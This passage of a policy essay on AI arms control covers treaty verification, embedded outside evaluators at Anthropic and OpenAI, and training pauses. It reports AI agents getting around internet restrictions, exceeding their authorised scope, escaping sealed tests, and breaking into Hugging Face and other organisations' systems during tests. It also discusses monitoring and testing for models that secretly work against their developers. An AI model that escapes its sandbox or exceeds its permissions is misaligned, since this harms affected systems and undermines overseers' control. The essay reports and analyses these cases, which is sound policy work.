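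The limits could instead be built into the weapons. An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only after an attack. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal to reassure anyone, and nobody must be able to trick them into detecting an attack that has not happened or missing one that has. A weapon that switches itself off outside a set area is easier to trust, because it only has to determine its own location. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they are not sure that it should.

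### What inspectors learn

Most of these promises depend on inspection, and inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) recalls this episode as a warning for AI and argues that both proposed numbers of inspections were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

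Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computing power and let monitors watch it. A large data centre is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a brewery. But the same data centre may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. Checking how its operators use the chips could reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings matter most to its security. Competing AI laboratories could copy some of what the checks reveal, and a government planning sabotage could use the information to choose targets.

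These problems can make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because inspectors can use the same software and data that reveal a forbidden training run to learn about permitted work.

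Better monitoring software could destroy an agreement. Suppose each inspection has a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the inspecting state wants at least a 90 per cent chance overall. It needs five inspections, which give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The host values the agreement at 25 and loses secrets worth 5 at each inspection, so it will accept up to five. Better software then raises the chance of detection at each inspection to 50 per cent, so the inspecting state needs only four. But the software also raises the host's loss at each inspection to 8, so the host will accept only three.

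Daley wants monitors to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. He calls this *filterability* and admits that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile government. He also recommends joint technical tests before governments settle into fixed positions. A group of scientists did this for nuclear tests over two decades. Results for AI would have to come much faster, because more efficient training methods could let a developer stay below the agreed limit and still build a model the limit was meant to catch.

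The agreement Daley describes would give warning without stopping anyone from building more powerful AI. A follower would usually welcome such an agreement. A leader that expected a short lead to become permanent would lose by giving warning, and Daley accepts that such a leader would have little reason to take part.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that the United States is in this position. They argue that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so an agreement that slowed everyone would mainly help China. American courts would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore them. They also think meaningful verification is impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon,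 with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the essay that makes this last argument, and that they edited it.)

Dodge and Hochberg also draw on history. Germany broke the limits that the Treaty of Versailles placed on its forces after the First World War, and the Soviet Union violated later agreements. The American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s spread nuclear knowledge that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and expertise.

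The argument about incentives is stronger than the one about verification. Other governments knew about the German violations and did nothing, so Versailles is better evidence that states fail to enforce agreements than that they cannot detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires governments to know where advanced chips are, which is much of what Daley's monitors would need to know. They concede that many chips get past export controls, but an incomplete count of chips is a problem for both policies.

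Whether the United States would benefit from refusing an agreement depends largely on how long its lead will last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, which would give the United States time to benefit from refusing. But open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months on many tests. If that continues, Washington would also gain from early warning, since it could be taken by surprise.

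### Letting outside evaluators in

AI laboratories also struggle to show that they are careful. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman quickly pledged the same for OpenAI. These pledges were easy to make, even for a careless developer, so only the terms that followed could distinguish one company from another.

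Letting evaluators in is evidence that a company is careful only if the evaluators are free to publish what they find. Suppose a company gains 20 units of trust by letting them in and loses 50 if they publish a damaging finding. A careful company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, so it expects to lose 5 and lets them in. A careless company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance and expects to lose 35, so it keeps them out. But if companies can suppress four out of five damaging findings, the careless company expects to lose only 7 and lets the evaluators in too.

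Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one remedy discussed was having employees watch the evaluators work. Another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what shows how risky a model is, which is Daley's problem on a smaller scale.

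Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo at length, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds some of Apollo's restrictions.

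| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo can talk to |
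| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

At least as described, Anthropic's terms would be harder for a careless company to accept than OpenAI's. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so refusing would be somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the arrangement because OpenAI made it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent company has sued OpenAI.

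OpenAI's agreement with METR is more open in one respect, because METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. It must do so within the agreed access and a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A company that knew its monitors were poor would have reason to avoid such an examination.

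Other details weaken the signal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The delay protects the public from attackers, but it also lets a company present its worst failures as already solved. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

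Anthropic's arrangements also have weak points. It named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already do business together. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but a careless company with enough money could spend as much, particularly on a partner that also helps to sell its products. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, wide access and protection for evaluators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026).

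Even with the best evaluator, outsiders have to trust evidence they cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared with METR. A competitor in San Francisco may accept METR's word, but an intelligence service in Beijing has less reason to. Neither company has named a Chinese organisation among its evaluators.

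The evaluators' work also concerns only the first of the two messages. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments are meant to examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. Apollo, for example, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. If it finds that they do not, a Chinese official will learn that OpenAI's models obey OpenAI, but nothing about what the American government might do with them.

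### Pauses and a shelved model

Unlike a pledge, a pause delays a company's work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it announced a wider pause on work with its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

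These pauses are moderately good evidence of caution. They delayed work that both companies wanted to finish, and two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead. But they followed failures that were already attracting attention from regulators and journalists. A careless company might also have paused, to calm its customers or because its systems were causing it trouble. Outsiders also couldn't independently confirm which work had stopped. A pause before any public failure, with an evaluator watching the computers, would be much harder for a careless company to imitate.

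In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause did, since the company lost the sales of a nearly finished product. A developer that cared only about the next few months would have been tempted to release it.

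But an agent that exceeds its instructions can also damage customers' systems and bring lawsuits, so even a company that cared only about profit might have held it back. By December AISI was reporting test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had only delayed its progress. The decision was also mixed evidence that OpenAI had its AI under control. Its tests had caught the problem and the company acted on them, but its training had produced a model it did not trust.

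### An accident as a display

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, unintentionally showing the world both real hacking ability and weak control. The incident is more convincing than a planned demonstration because a company has strong reasons to exaggerate its control over its AI, but no obvious reason to fake an embarrassing loss of it. A rival government could come to see an accident as more likely and deliberate use as a little less likely, because military planners can't easily rely on a weapon that ignores its instructions.

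Outsiders still learned less than they might have. The three outside researchers who investigated had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained. California later sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

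Whether such news makes a competing laboratory more careful depends on what that laboratory wants. Suppose it values slowing down together with its rival at 50, racing together at 20, slowing down alone at 0 and racing alone at 40. It will slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so proof of the rival's restraint could change its decision. If racing alone is worth 70, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. Assurance can help laboratories that would like to slow down together, but a laboratory that mainly wants to win could use a rival's pause to get ahead.

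Several laboratories changed their behaviour after July. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions by other developers. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. It then paused some training and invited METR in. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

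OpenAI's accident was probably one of several causes. Anthropic had its own incidents to explain, and CNBC links Amodei's call for a slower pace to researchers who had left the company warning about the technology. The changes mostly affected how laboratories test, monitor and report on their models. GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra both came out within two months of the break-in, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down.
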